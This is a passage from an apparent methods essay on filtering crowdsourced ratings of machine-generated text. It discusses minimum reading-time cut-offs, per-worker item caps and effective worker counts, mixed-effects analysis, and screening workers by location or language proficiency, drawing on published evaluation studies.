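| 350 words a minute | 26 s | 36 s |

The first teachers in the 2021 study averaged 69.8 seconds per human-written story, including the ratings. A minimum time based on 130 words a minute would therefore have excluded at least the fastest teacher. Since the teachers were the best raters in the study, 130 words a minute is too slow a reading speed to use for a cut-off.

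Karpinska and colleagues called their 40-second minimum a low bar, and for an average reader it is. If the ratings take ten seconds, a worker has 30 seconds to read a 150-word story, which requires 300 words a minute, or somewhat less for the many stories that were a little shorter. But 300 words a minute is within the normal range that the Dutch team used, and someone who reads at 350 and rates in ten seconds would finish in 36 seconds and fail. The minimum will filter out a worker who spends 13 seconds per story, but it may also filter out a few people who simply read fast.

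Requesters can check a proposed minimum time by timing people they trust on the same task. The fastest of three teachers took about 50 seconds, so a 40-second minimum is about 20% below that. Three teachers are too few to show how fast a careful rater can work, but their times are better evidence than a general reading speed because they include reading the prompt, filling in the form and deciding on ratings.

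When texts vary in length, it makes more sense to set the limit per word. The Dutch app did this and reduced a user's points gradually, without deleting any answers. Users who took between 0.17 and 0.27 seconds a word kept their full score for speed. Someone who took 0.15 seconds had the score multiplied by 0.15 ÷ 0.17, or 0.88. Users also lost points for slow answers, so at 0.40 seconds a word the multiplier was 0.27 ÷ 0.40, or 0.675. A gradual penalty avoids treating 39 seconds and 41 seconds as completely different. Researchers could use similar multipliers to weight the ratings.

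### Fixed cut-offs in other studies

Other researchers have set fixed minimum times, some of which were very lenient. For *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, He and colleagues, 2020), 602 MTurk workers rated machine-written news sentences in sets of ten. The researchers removed workers who spent less than 45 seconds on a set, or 4.5 seconds a sentence. The sentences were 40 to 50 subwords (words or parts of words) long. Even if such a sentence contained only 30 words, a worker could pass by reading at 400 words a minute and choosing the ratings instantly. The filter removed 51 workers, about 8%.

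Nadeem and colleagues also used a relative rule. They collected 25 ratings of each sentence and averaged only those from the 20 slowest workers, because they had concluded from manual inspection that time was a good indicator of quality. A relative rule requires no assumption about reading speed, since it compares people who rated the same text. But this one discards a fifth of the ratings even if all 25 workers read carefully, and it favours anyone who leaves the page open. With the usual three ratings per story, dropping the fastest one would remove a third of the data.

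*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), in which workers rated 1,056 stories on six criteria, rejected any judgment made in under 30 seconds. The researchers expected the task to take 90 to 120 seconds, partly because each HIT also showed a human story for comparison. They also asked workers to write the name of the first character mentioned, a check that did not depend on time. This catches workers who never look at the story, but a worker may be able to answer from the opening lines and skip the rest.

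That study applied its limit to single judgments, while the 2021 rule applied to a worker's median. In the earlier three-HIT example, a 40-second limit on each observed time would keep the first rating and remove the other two, although the worker spent 13 seconds on each. Judging workers by their medians avoids this inconsistency, but it also discards the rating of the occasional story that a hasty worker did read.

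*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) applied a 20-second minimum to a writing task rather than a rating task. Workers on CrowdFlower wrote restaurant descriptions from lists of facts, and the platform removed anyone who finished a page in less than 20 seconds, about the time the researchers expected a page to take. The researchers could also check the writing itself, and their page blocked texts that were too short or that a worker had already submitted. Ratings give a requester much less to inspect, so time matters more in a rating task, but a minimum for writing a description doesn't indicate how long it takes to read a story.

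### What the 40-second rule changed

The rule removed 42% of ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual runs. The paper's introduction instead gives 42% as the share of workers who took under 40 seconds. That share may well have been smaller, because fast workers often rated more stories than others.

Part of the wide range probably comes from a few prolific workers. If one person supplies 120 of a run's 600 ratings, whether that person's median time is 39 or 41 seconds changes the share removed by 20 percentage points. When workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 10,000 approved HITs to take part, the time filter still removed 35% of their ratings, so a good approval history is a poor substitute for measuring time.

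The table compares the day 2 scores before and after filtering with the teachers' scores for the same human stories.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All day 2 workers | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers with a median of at least 40 s | 4.04 | 4.33 | 3.74 | 3.67 |
| Teachers | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |

All four averages moved towards the teachers' scores, though only coherence changed much. If the filter removed 42% of that day's ratings, the removed coherence ratings must have averaged about 3.35, closer to the middle of the scale. One would expect such an average from workers who rated mostly coherent stories without reading them.

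The average relevance score hardly changed, but the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, rose from 1.08 to 1.34, close to the teachers' 1.38. Perhaps the slower workers noticed which stories ignored their prompts and used more of the scale, or they may have disagreed with each other more.

Agreement would help decide between these explanations, but the paper omits it because so many ratings were missing. The researchers could still have calculated alpha for the stories that kept at least two ratings. If 42% of the ratings disappeared at random, about 124 of the 200 stories (62%) would keep at least two of their three ratings, and about 15 would lose all three. The real losses would be more uneven, because each removed worker had rated a particular set of stories.

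The higher coherence score is encouraging, but it comes from a single run in which a high score was expected. A filter that happened to remove strict workers would have produced the same increase. Filtered scores for GPT-2's stories could have ruled this out. If the fast workers were clicking near the middle of the scale, removing them should lower the scores for bad text, including the relevance scores of GPT-2's stories. If those scores had risen too, the filter would have been keeping generous workers.

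### A filter that left agreement unchanged

Zhang and colleagues found that filtering workers by time did not improve agreement. Of the 276 unscreened workers who had judged how much of one summary's content appeared in another, they kept only the 25 who had spent longer than the suggested reading time and had finished at least three HITs. Alpha stayed at about 0.08.

This doesn't contradict the change in the 2021 scores, since an average can improve without any change in agreement. If careful readers give nearly all the human stories a 4 or a 5 for coherence but differ over which deserve the 5, removing people who click 3 will raise the average. But alpha can stay near zero, because the remaining workers don't consistently rank one story above another. Even the teachers agreed little about the coherence of these stories, so a perfect filter might not have raised agreement much on day 2.

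The screened workers agreed much more on the summary task, however, so low agreement was not inevitable. The time filter must have kept many workers who spent enough time but still rated differently from one another. One likely reason is that reading the summaries was easier than answering the questions. The summaries were often only a sentence or two, while each HIT asked eight questions about which facts appeared in both texts. A worker could read every word and still answer carelessly or misunderstand the question.

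How the researchers measured time may also have weakened the filter. They appear to have measured from acceptance to submission, which includes the time a HIT spends waiting in another tab. A worker who accepted ten HITs together could have rushed through all of them and still passed the reading-time test. The requirement to finish at least three HITs may have made this worse. Workers completed only about two HITs on average, so the requirement excluded many who had no chance to hold several at once, and favoured the prolific workers who in 2021 were often the fastest. The time limit was therefore not the only reason the pool fell from 276 workers to 25.

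The study probably did not test filtering by observed time, so its result is only weak evidence against that method. It is better evidence that spending enough time to read a text does not make someone a good judge of it. Even accurate time measurements could not have identified workers who misunderstood the questions.

### Fast readers and slow clickers

A short time on task is much stronger evidence of inattention than a long time is of careful work. Thirteen seconds is too short to read the story, but two minutes may mean careful reading, slow reading, or a tab left open while the worker does something else. A stricter minimum will not catch inattentive workers who take their time, and workers who know the limit can wait before submitting. Window-focus records would show when a worker switched to another tab, but not when they were looking at a phone.

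The average times in the 2021 study show how misleading long times can be. The researchers measured both groups' times themselves and adjusted the workers' times for overlapping HITs.

| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 135.3 s | 91.5 s |
| Teachers | 69.8 s | 87.3 s |

The workers took about twice as long as the teachers to rate the human stories, but the teachers were far better at telling these stories from GPT-2's, so the workers' extra time does not seem to reflect greater care. Some workers may have needed longer because they had little practice, but much of the extra time was probably spent waiting. The reported times are means, which a few long gaps can greatly increase. If a worker spends 20 seconds on each of nine HITs and 20 minutes on the tenth because of a break, the mean is 138 seconds and the median is 20.

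The paper's remarks about pay support this explanation. At 20 cents a story, a worker who really spent 135 seconds on each would earn $5.32 an hour. Karpinska and colleagues set the payment to reach at least $14 an hour, assuming 50 to 55 seconds per story, and reported that workers earned substantially more on average because they finished so quickly. The 135-second figure and the higher earnings can both be true if most HITs took well under a minute and a few had very long gaps.

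The teachers slowed down by 25% when they moved to GPT-2's stories, even though they had already rated 200 others and could have been expected to speed up. They said these stories were harder to rate. The workers were 32% faster on GPT-2's stories, but different people rated each set, so this doesn't show that anyone sped up when the text got worse. If the same workers rated both kinds of text, a requester could check whether they slowed down for difficult stories. This would be more informative than checking their average speed, because people who generally read quickly would not be penalized.

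A time filter may be unfair mainly to fast, skilled readers, especially those just below the limit. A worker with a median of 13 seconds cannot plausibly have read the stories, but one with a median of 37 seconds may have. A requester could look for other evidence that the second worker read them, such as correct answers about a story's ending or lower relevance scores when the prompt doesn't match. Very fast completion can also be a sign that a worker used a language model, which would be a reason to exclude the ratings regardless of their quality.

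Excluding ratings from an analysis also harms workers less than rejecting their HITs, which denies them the fee. *A Data-Driven Analysis* found that rejected HITs accounted for 0.7% of the working time on HITs with a known outcome, but noted that workers are sensitive to rejection because a low approval rate can shut them out of other tasks. A requester who pays for all completed work and excludes the fastest ratings later can correct a badly chosen time limit without any worker having lost pay or approval rating.

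Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the results may be tempted to report the most convenient ranking of the systems. A filter can remove anywhere from 20% to 72% of the ratings, so limits of 30, 40 and 50 seconds may produce three different rankings. It is safer to fix the limit in advance and report the results with and without the filter.

### Removing unusual ratings instead

Researchers sometimes remove ratings as outliers because of their values, not the time spent on them. *Results of Crowdsourcing Human Evaluation of Synthetic Simplification* (Vandeghinste, Vanroy and van Doeselaar, 2026), which had 384 respondents and nearly 25,000 responses, used this kind of outlier removal. Its Dutch app used answering speed to calculate points, but the outlier rule did not use time.

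The full paper, which Grisot and Kontino included in *Selected papers from the CLARIN Annual Conference 2025*, explains the rule. Users rated sentences by moving a slider on a hidden 100-unit scale. The researchers removed ratings that lay more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. They adjusted this limit until alpha passed 0.667, a common standard for acceptable agreement, and ended up with limits of 0.7 or 0.8. The cut raised alpha on the six questions from between 0.10 and 0.17 to between 0.70 and 0.79, and left 42% to 57% of the ratings.

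Limits this narrow remove many careful ratings along with the careless mistakes. If the ratings were normally distributed, only about 52% would lie within 0.7 standard deviations of the mean and 58% within 0.8, so the rule would discard roughly half of them even if everyone had read carefully. Even random slider positions would show much more agreement after such a cut.

The effect on the study's conclusions was mostly small:

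| Share of texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification scored at least 50 for accuracy | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Simplification scored at least 70 for accuracy | 48.6% | 61.2% |
| Original rated more complex | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Simplification rated more fluent | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Simplification rated clearer | 79.6% | 80.4% |

The share of simplifications with high accuracy scores rose by almost 13 percentage points, from a minority to a majority. The other figures changed little, even though the researchers had discarded about half the data and alpha had increased several-fold. Averages can be fairly stable even when individual ratings disagree, especially if the disagreements go in both directions.

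A time filter could have given the team a more independent check. If unusually fast answers had also been unusually far from the mean, that would have suggested carelessness. If people who read at a normal speed had given just as many unusual ratings, the disagreement would more likely have come from the questions or from real differences of opinion, and removing those ratings would have hidden something true about the texts.

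## Limiting how many items one worker rates

An item cap is the maximum number of items that one worker may rate. It limits how much any one worker can shift the results, whether that worker clicks at random or reads carefully but rates strictly.

Papers report the number of ratings per item more often than a cap on items per worker, and the two are easy to confuse. The 2021 study collected three ratings for each of 200 stories, or 600 in all. These could have come from three workers who each rated every story or from 600 who rated one each. A cap of 20 stories per worker would have guaranteed at least 30 workers (600 ÷ 20). The number could still have been higher, because many workers stop long before they reach a limit.

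Some researchers set a minimum number of items instead. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their highest qualification only to workers who finished all ten HITs of a trial task. A minimum removes occasional workers, which gives prolific workers a larger share of the ratings.

Without a cap, a few people tend to do most of the work. Most workers in the 2021 study rated one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half, and Karpinska and colleagues noted that earlier research had found the same pattern in most MTurk tasks. The pattern also appears in data used to train chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had MTurk workers talk to language models and choose the better of two replies. When the researchers decided whose work to check, they found that roughly 20 workers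 had supplied about 80% of the data.

### How differences between workers affect an average

Suppose W workers supply equal shares of N ratings of one system's stories. Each worker has a personal level of strictness that moves all of that worker's ratings up or down. Call the standard deviation of these shifts σ_w. Call the standard deviation of everything else σ_e, which includes how a worker happens to react to a particular story. Then:

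variance of the system's average = σ_w² ÷ W + σ_e² ÷ N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the average that an unlimited supply of similar workers would give the same stories. Collecting more ratings from the same people reduces only the second term of the variance.

The table uses 600 ratings, with σ_w = 0.6 and σ_e = 0.9. These values are illustrative, but they give the ratings an overall standard deviation of 1.08, within the range that the 2021 study reported.

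| Workers | Ratings each | Variance from worker differences | Variance from everything else | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.1200 | 0.00135 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0060 | 0.00135 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.00135 | 0.05 |

With three workers, almost all the uncertainty comes from which three were chosen. Even if they rated a million stories, the standard error would still be 0.35. A test that treated the 600 ratings as independent would estimate the standard error as 0.04 in every row, which is about eight times too small for three workers and nearly right for 300.

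Real workers rarely take equal shares. To allow for this, a researcher can replace W with the effective number of workers:

effective number of workers = 1 ÷ (sum of each worker's squared share of the ratings)

The effective number is 60 if 60 workers have equal shares, but close to 1 if one person supplies nearly everything, however many others took part. Based on the Anthropic figures, it is at most about 31, even if the 20 busiest workers had equal shares and hundreds of others supplied the remaining 20%.

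A hypothetical study resembling the 2021 runs has 145 workers and 600 ratings. Five workers rate 64 stories each, which makes 320 ratings, and the other 140 rate two each. The effective number of workers is only 17, and the standard error is 0.15. The next table shows the effect of a cap if new workers, also rating two stories each, replaced the lost ratings.

| Cap | Ratings from each of the five busiest | Other workers | Effective number of workers | Standard error |
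|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 140 | 17 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 20 | 250 | 120 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 275 | 225 | 0.05 |

A moderate cap of 20 items per worker brings most of the benefit here. Lowering it to 10 adds little, because at 20 the five busy workers already no longer dominate the ratings.

This example may help to explain the 2021 result in which likability rose by 0.36 between two days although the stories were the same. If the 600 ratings on each day had been independent, the difference would be almost six standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance. With an effective number of 17 workers a day, it would be only 1.7 standard errors, which is fairly common.

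Using more workers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. If the typical worker overrates the relevance of GPT-2's stories, 300 workers will overrate it about as much as three, and the smaller standard error will make the wrong answer look more certain. A cap of ten stories per worker also stops one careless worker from rating all 64, but it doesn't stop other careless workers from rating the remaining 54.

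### Strictness cancels, but taste does not

Researchers usually care more about the difference between systems than about either system's average rating. If every worker rates the same number of texts from each system, the workers' general strictness cancels out of that difference, as it does in the side-by-side task from 2021.

A worker's liking for one system remains. If system A writes ornate prose and system B writes plainly, a reader who loves ornate prose will put A further ahead than most people would, on every story. Suppose the lead that individual workers give A has a standard deviation of 0.3, and each system receives 600 ratings. The standard error of the difference is then:

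| Workers | A different group rates each system | The same workers rate both equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per group | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60 per group | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Having the same people rate both systems helps a great deal, but three people are still too few to show whether a difference of 0.2 points is real. A cap can't guarantee that each worker rates the two systems equally often, because someone who stops at 20 stories may have rated 15 from one system and five from the other. The requester has to build that balance into the task.

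This kind of balance also helps when the raters are professionals. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments, most of them single sentences, from professional translators who marked each error and its severity. It simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and counted two studies as consistent if every significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way in the second. Giving the same rater all the systems' translations of a document, instead of assigning translations without restriction, roughly doubled the rate of consistent results for English–German.

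### Sixty workers with equal shares

The most thorough study of how to divide rating work among crowd workers is *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), which concerns summaries of news articles. It first surveyed 105 papers on new summarization systems that leading venues had published from 2017 to 2019. Of these papers, 58 included human comparisons of systems, with 95 separate studies in all. The total number of raters was missing for 58 of the 95 studies. Only 26 studies had a full description of who rated what, including just six of the 49 crowdsourced ones. Without that description, readers couldn't calculate the effective number of workers in the other 43 crowdsourced studies.

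For their own experiment, Steen and Markert took 100 news articles, each with a human-written reference summary and one summary from each of four systems. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, so each block had 25 summaries. Three workers from Prolific judged each block, and nobody could judge more than one. Each version of the task therefore had 60 workers and 1,500 judgments. Every worker judged exactly 25 summaries, five from each source, so the design set both a maximum and a minimum per worker.

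The experiment covered coherence and repetition. For each, one group of workers scored the summaries on a seven-point scale and another ranked the five summaries of each article. Split-half reliability is an average over 1,000 random splits of the judgments.

| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, scale | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
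| Repetition, scale | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Workers often disagreed about a particular summary, but the two halves of the data gave nearly the same results for the systems. Even within one half, each average combines about 150 judgments from about 30 people, so their individual quirks mostly cancel out. Alpha could have been just as low, or just as high, if three people had supplied every judgment, so it doesn't show whether a few workers dominate the data.

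The reliability figures are impressive, but a high correlation was fairly easy to reach because there were only five scores and some were far apart. The coherence averages, for instance, ran from 3.52 to 5.25. Halves that correlate at 0.96 may still disagree about which of two close scores is higher. On coherence, Steen and Markert could not separate the human-written summaries, at 4.33, from one of the systems, at 4.17.

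### False positives with few workers

In the same study, Steen and Markert measured how often a standard test finds a difference between systems when none exists. They fitted a statistical model to their workers' scores to estimate how much people vary in strictness and in their preferences among systems. They then set the true quality of all the systems equal and generated artificial ratings from the model. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three judgments per summary. Only the number of workers changed, from three who each judged every article to 300 who each judged one.

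The researchers applied two common tests to 2,000 simulated studies of each design. Since the systems were equally good, a test at the 5% level should have reported a significant difference in about 5% of the studies. With three workers, it did so in about 40%, and with 60 workers, in about 8%. The rate fell to 5% only when each worker judged a single article and the researchers averaged the judgments of each article before testing.

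Every simulated worker judged all the systems equally often, so differences in strictness could not have favoured any system. The false positives with three workers must have come mainly from taste. If two of the three happen to prefer one system's style, they prefer it in article after article, and the test treats 200 judgements as independent evidence when they reflect only two people's opinions.

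*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) supports this with different data. Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real human judgments to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. In one dataset, all 123 raters had judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings and a measure based on majority votes, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, as if raters' habits did not carry over between conversations, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In a second dataset, raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures, but only to 1,000 on others.

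### Correcting for busy workers in the analysis

Researchers who already have lopsided data can deal with part of the problem through a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much workers differ along with how much systems differ. A simple version is:

rating = system's average + worker's strictness + worker's liking for that system + effect of the text + remaining variation

The model treats the workers as a sample from a larger population. If only three people took part, there is little evidence about how much such people vary, so the margin of error for the systems is wide. Steen and Markert recommend a form of this model for ordered scores, which does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They also allow for some articles being easier for one system to summarize than for another. As far as they knew, nobody had used such models to evaluate summaries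 before. About half of the studies in their survey reported no significance test, and most of the rest used tests that assume independent ratings.

A mixed-effects model also changes how much each person counts. When it estimates one system's average and workers differ only in strictness, the weight of a worker with n ratings is proportional to:

1 ÷ (σ_w² + σ_e² ÷ n)

In the hypothetical study with 145 workers, someone who rated 64 stories would get about twice the weight of someone who rated two, compared with 32 times the weight in a plain average. The standard error would fall from 0.15 to 0.07, about the same as with a cap of 20, and the requester would not have to recruit more workers or discard any ratings. Averaging each worker's ratings and then averaging across workers would do nearly as well.

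This is a strong argument that a cap is not essential, but it holds only if enough other people took part. If three workers supplied all the ratings, the model can be used to estimate the uncertainty but cannot reduce it. In Steen and Markert's simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when there were few workers, even with the correct analysis. The extra weight on occasional workers may also be undesirable if they had not yet learned the task.

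Researchers can avoid the more complicated model by dividing the items into fixed blocks in advance and assigning different workers to each block. They can then average all the ratings within each block and run an ordinary test on the block averages, which are independent of each other. Steen and Markert point out that the data are unlikely to divide this neatly if people rate as many texts as they like.

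Another correction puts workers' ratings on a common scale by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Riley and colleagues found that this made rankings more consistent, especially when a few translators had done most of the work, although in English–German it did not fully correct the imbalance. It works poorly for crowd workers who rate only one or two stories, because a single rating has no standard deviation and two different ratings always become the same pair of values, whether they were 1 and 5 or 4 and 5.

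### One rating per text

A requester with money for 600 ratings can buy three for each of 200 stories or one for each of 600. Most researchers collect several ratings per item, but Steen and Markert, like Riley and colleagues, recommend collecting one when comparing systems.

A second rating of the same story mainly improves the estimate for that story, while a rating of a new story also adds evidence about how the system handles different prompts. Steen and Markert compared the two approaches with equal numbers of judgments. The system scores were usually closer to the results of the full study, and never further from them, when each worker had a separate set of articles than when several workers shared the same articles. Separate sets also made it more likely that a study would detect real differences, and this advantage was largest in small studies. In the translation data, studies with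 one rating per document gave more consistent rankings than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. Its simulations, based on seven datasets, suggest that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. However, the paper compares two models by how closely they match the responses of a large pool of people. If people disagree about an item, it takes many responses to estimate what the pool would say. A researcher who only wants to know which system's stories get higher average ratings doesn't need a precise score for any one story.

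With only one rating per story, the researcher can't calculate agreement between workers or tell whether a strange score comes from the story or the worker. One solution is to have several workers rate a small shared set of stories and give each worker different stories for the rest.

### Equal workloads do not always help

No published study appears to have compared capped and uncapped crowd ratings of the same texts. The closest evidence comes from Riley and colleagues, who varied how evenly their simulated studies divided the work among six or seven professional translators. Equal workloads gave the most consistent rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads did for English–Chinese.

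The researchers attribute this to how the two groups disagreed. They measured agreement between pairs of raters with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Agreement between pairs of raters | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems over all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

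The English–Chinese raters often disagreed about a single document but reached similar rankings after many. It therefore mattered little which of them rated most of the documents, as long as that person rated enough. Dividing the documents among more people gave each person a small, noisy sample. The English–German raters kept more of their differences even after many documents, so it was safer to include all of them equally.

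The simulation may also have favoured unequal workloads. The English–Chinese data consisted of two sets of documents, each with its own three raters. In the most unequal studies, one of the three raters for each set rated nearly all of it, which leaves only nine possible pairs of main raters. About one comparison in nine would then be between two studies with nearly identical ratings, which would agree regardless of the raters' quality.

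Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. They caution that their advice may apply less well to non-experts. Crowd workers probably resemble the English–German raters more, since they differ in care and language skill as well as in judgment, but that is a guess. Researchers could test the effect of a cap directly by collecting ratings of the same stories several times with a cap and several times without one, then checking which averages varied less between repetitions.

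### Why a very low cap can backfire

The best cap would be one item per worker if only the variance formula mattered, but a requester learns almost nothing about someone who rates only one story. Zhang and colleagues needed at least eight completed HITs, each with four summaries, before they could show that a worker's ratings differed from random noise.

Workers need time to learn the task. The teachers in the 2021 study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, so a cap of ten might stop people just as their ratings became consistent. Each new worker also has to read the instructions. If that takes three minutes and each story takes one, a worker who rates two stories spends 60% of the time on instructions, compared with 11% for someone who rates 25.

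Workers who complete many items are sometimes more accurate than those who complete few. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 workers who had passed a test marked disease names in medical abstracts. The researchers scored them against an answer key with the F-measure, which rewards finding the names without marking anything else and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.764 for all workers, 0.767 for those who had done more than ten abstracts and 0.791 for the 23 who had done at least a hundred. Scores also varied more among the occasional workers.

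Practice may not be the reason, since people who found the task easy may have stayed longer. The researchers also mixed in test questions with known answers and blocked one worker who kept getting them wrong. The 2021 story study had neither safeguard, and its busiest workers were often among the fastest. A low cap therefore makes more sense when the requester knows little about the workers than when the workers have already passed a good test.

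Having fewer workers also makes it practical to check each one. The Anthropic researchers read conversations by their 20 or so busiest workers, judged the workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their writing was, and kept working with those who did well. When Anthropic's staff later compared their own choices with the crowd workers' choices, the two groups still agreed only about 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

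### Choosing and enforcing a cap

If each worker may rate at most c items, the effective number of workers for N ratings is at least N ÷ c, however unevenly the ratings are divided. A requester can therefore choose the cap based on the precision she needs. With the values used earlier, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 42 effective workers, so 600 ratings would need a cap of 14. A cap of 25 would guarantee at least 24 effective workers and a standard error of no more than 0.13. The values of σ_w and σ_e differ from task to task, but a requester can estimate them roughly with a small pilot in which a few dozen people rate the same stories.

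Published caps vary widely in strength. *Style Over Substance* (2023), in which MTurk workers chose the better of two model answers, allowed each worker at most 20 judgments. The 377 workers averaged 14 each, so the effective number of workers was at least about 260. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023) allowed each worker to label at most 20% of the tweets in a task. Since two workers labelled each tweet, as few as ten people could have done all the work. That minimum would stay at ten if the task had more tweets, whereas a fixed cap requires more workers as a study grows.

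MTurk had no built-in limit on how many HITs one worker could complete in a batch, and Karpinska and colleagues warned that some of their recommendations would require a custom set-up on an outside server. Other platforms make limits easier to set. Prolific lets researchers enter a maximum number of submissions per participant, and the study disappears from a participant's dashboard once they reach it. The crowdwork company Appen has a similar setting for judgments per contributor, as well as one for the minimum time per page.

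Prolific limits the number of submissions per participant, not the number of stories, so a maximum of two submissions with ten stories each lets one participant rate up to 20 stories. Prolific also warns that participants may be able to reopen an external survey link after finishing, so the survey software has to block repeat entries. None of these settings will stop someone with several accounts from exceeding the limit.

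The simplest method, which Steen and Markert used, is to put a fixed block of items in a single submission and allow each person only one submission. For two story-writing systems, a block could contain ten prompts with one story from each system, in random order. Everyone who finishes then rates 20 stories, ten from each system, so nobody can dominate the results, and a worker's general strictness cancels out when the systems are compared.

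## Testing language and rating ability before the task

An item cap limits how many bad ratings one worker can submit, but a worker who can't follow the text will still rate badly up to the cap. Requesters therefore try to screen workers before the task starts. Many check something easy to observe, such as the country a worker logs in from, and hope it indicates an ability to judge text.

### Location, native language, proficiency and rating ability

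Researchers often treat location, native language, proficiency and rating ability as one condition, although a worker can easily have one without another.

| Condition | Usual check | Who may pass and still rate badly | Who may fail and still rate well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in an English-speaking country | Internet address or account details | A resident who reads English poorly | A fluent reader in Amsterdam |
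| Native speaker of English | The worker's own statement | Someone who claims it to get the work | A fluent second-language reader |
| Proficient in English | A scored language test | A fluent reader who skims the story | A careful reader with a modest vocabulary |
| Able to do the rating task | A sample of the task, scored against expert answers | Someone who stops trying once admitted | A good reader who disagrees with the experts |

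Dušek and colleagues, whose workers wrote restaurant descriptions, admitted only workers with internet addresses in Canada, the UK or the US. They stated in the task's title and instructions that participants must be native English speakers, and assumed that those who took part probably were. *Context Does Matter* (2024) recruited US workers with Amazon's Masters status to judge dialogue systems, "to ensure proficient language understanding". Amazon gave that status for good performance on the platform, and neither study's requirements tested workers' English.

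The terms "proficiency test" and "qualification task" are sometimes confused. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) uses "proficiency test" for a sample of the task's own questions, usually 10% to 25% of the total. This is a qualification task, because it measures whether people can do the particular job rather than how well they know the language.

*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) checked workers' backgrounds separately from their ability to do the task, which was to label how two pieces of text relate, for example as cause and effect. Workers on Prolific had to be native English speakers, live in one of four countries and hold an undergraduate degree. They then labelled a sample text, and only those who got at least half of it right could continue.

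Most papers do not report how well the raters knew the language. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. In these tasks, people labelled, wrote or rated text. The papers reported the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of the tasks and their expertise for 86.5%. The proficiency figure for the whole field may be lower, because the sample included only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation, and such papers probably describe it more fully.

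### Workers outside English-speaking countries

In one of the 2021 runs, Karpinska and colleagues reversed their location filter, admitting only workers from countries where English is not the main language. They kept the same human stories and approval requirements. The table compares the average scores from this run with those from the three earlier days and gives Krippendorff's alpha for the new run in brackets.

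| Workers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries, three days | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.37 to 3.73 |
| Other countries | 3.82 (0.03) | 3.45 (−0.01) | 3.25 (0.03) | 3.32 (−0.09) |

The difference is clearest for coherence, where the new score was 0.47 below the lowest of the three days, while those days differed from each other by only 0.19. The new relevance score was 0.21 below the lowest day, less than the 0.25 by which the three days varied. The researchers found both differences significant, but they treated all ratings as independent in their tests, so the relevance result is much less certain than it looks.

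An alpha near zero is weak evidence against these workers in particular, because workers from English-speaking countries had an alpha of −0.03 for both grammar and coherence on day 2.

Poor English would explain a low coherence score, since a reader who loses track of the sentences will think they don't fit together, but so would carelessness. The ratings that the time filter removed on day 2 must have averaged about 3.35 for coherence, close to the 3.45 here, and those came from workers in English-speaking countries who hurried. Applying the time filter to the new run and checking whether the gap remained would help separate the two explanations. The workers also saw no GPT-2 stories, so we can't tell from this run whether they were worse at telling good stories from bad ones or just stricter.

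### Why location is a weak stand-in

A worker can fake a location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a computer in another country. Karpinska and colleagues cite one study that found many workers used VPNs to reach tasks reserved for workers in the US, and other studies that found such workers supplied poorer data. A location filter may therefore still admit some workers who supply poor data.

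Even an accurate location is weak evidence of an individual worker's English proficiency. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that many US residents do not use English as their main language.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 workers live in English-speaking countries and 90% of them read English well enough for the task, compared with half of the 300 who live elsewhere. Without a location filter, 78% of the pool can do the task. A perfect filter raises this to 90%, but it excludes 150 capable readers and keeps 70 workers who can't do the task. If 100 of the workers abroad use VPNs to get past the filter, and half of those read English well enough, the filter raises the share only to 85%. A test of English could keep the 150 capable readers abroad and remove the 70 workers who can't do the task.

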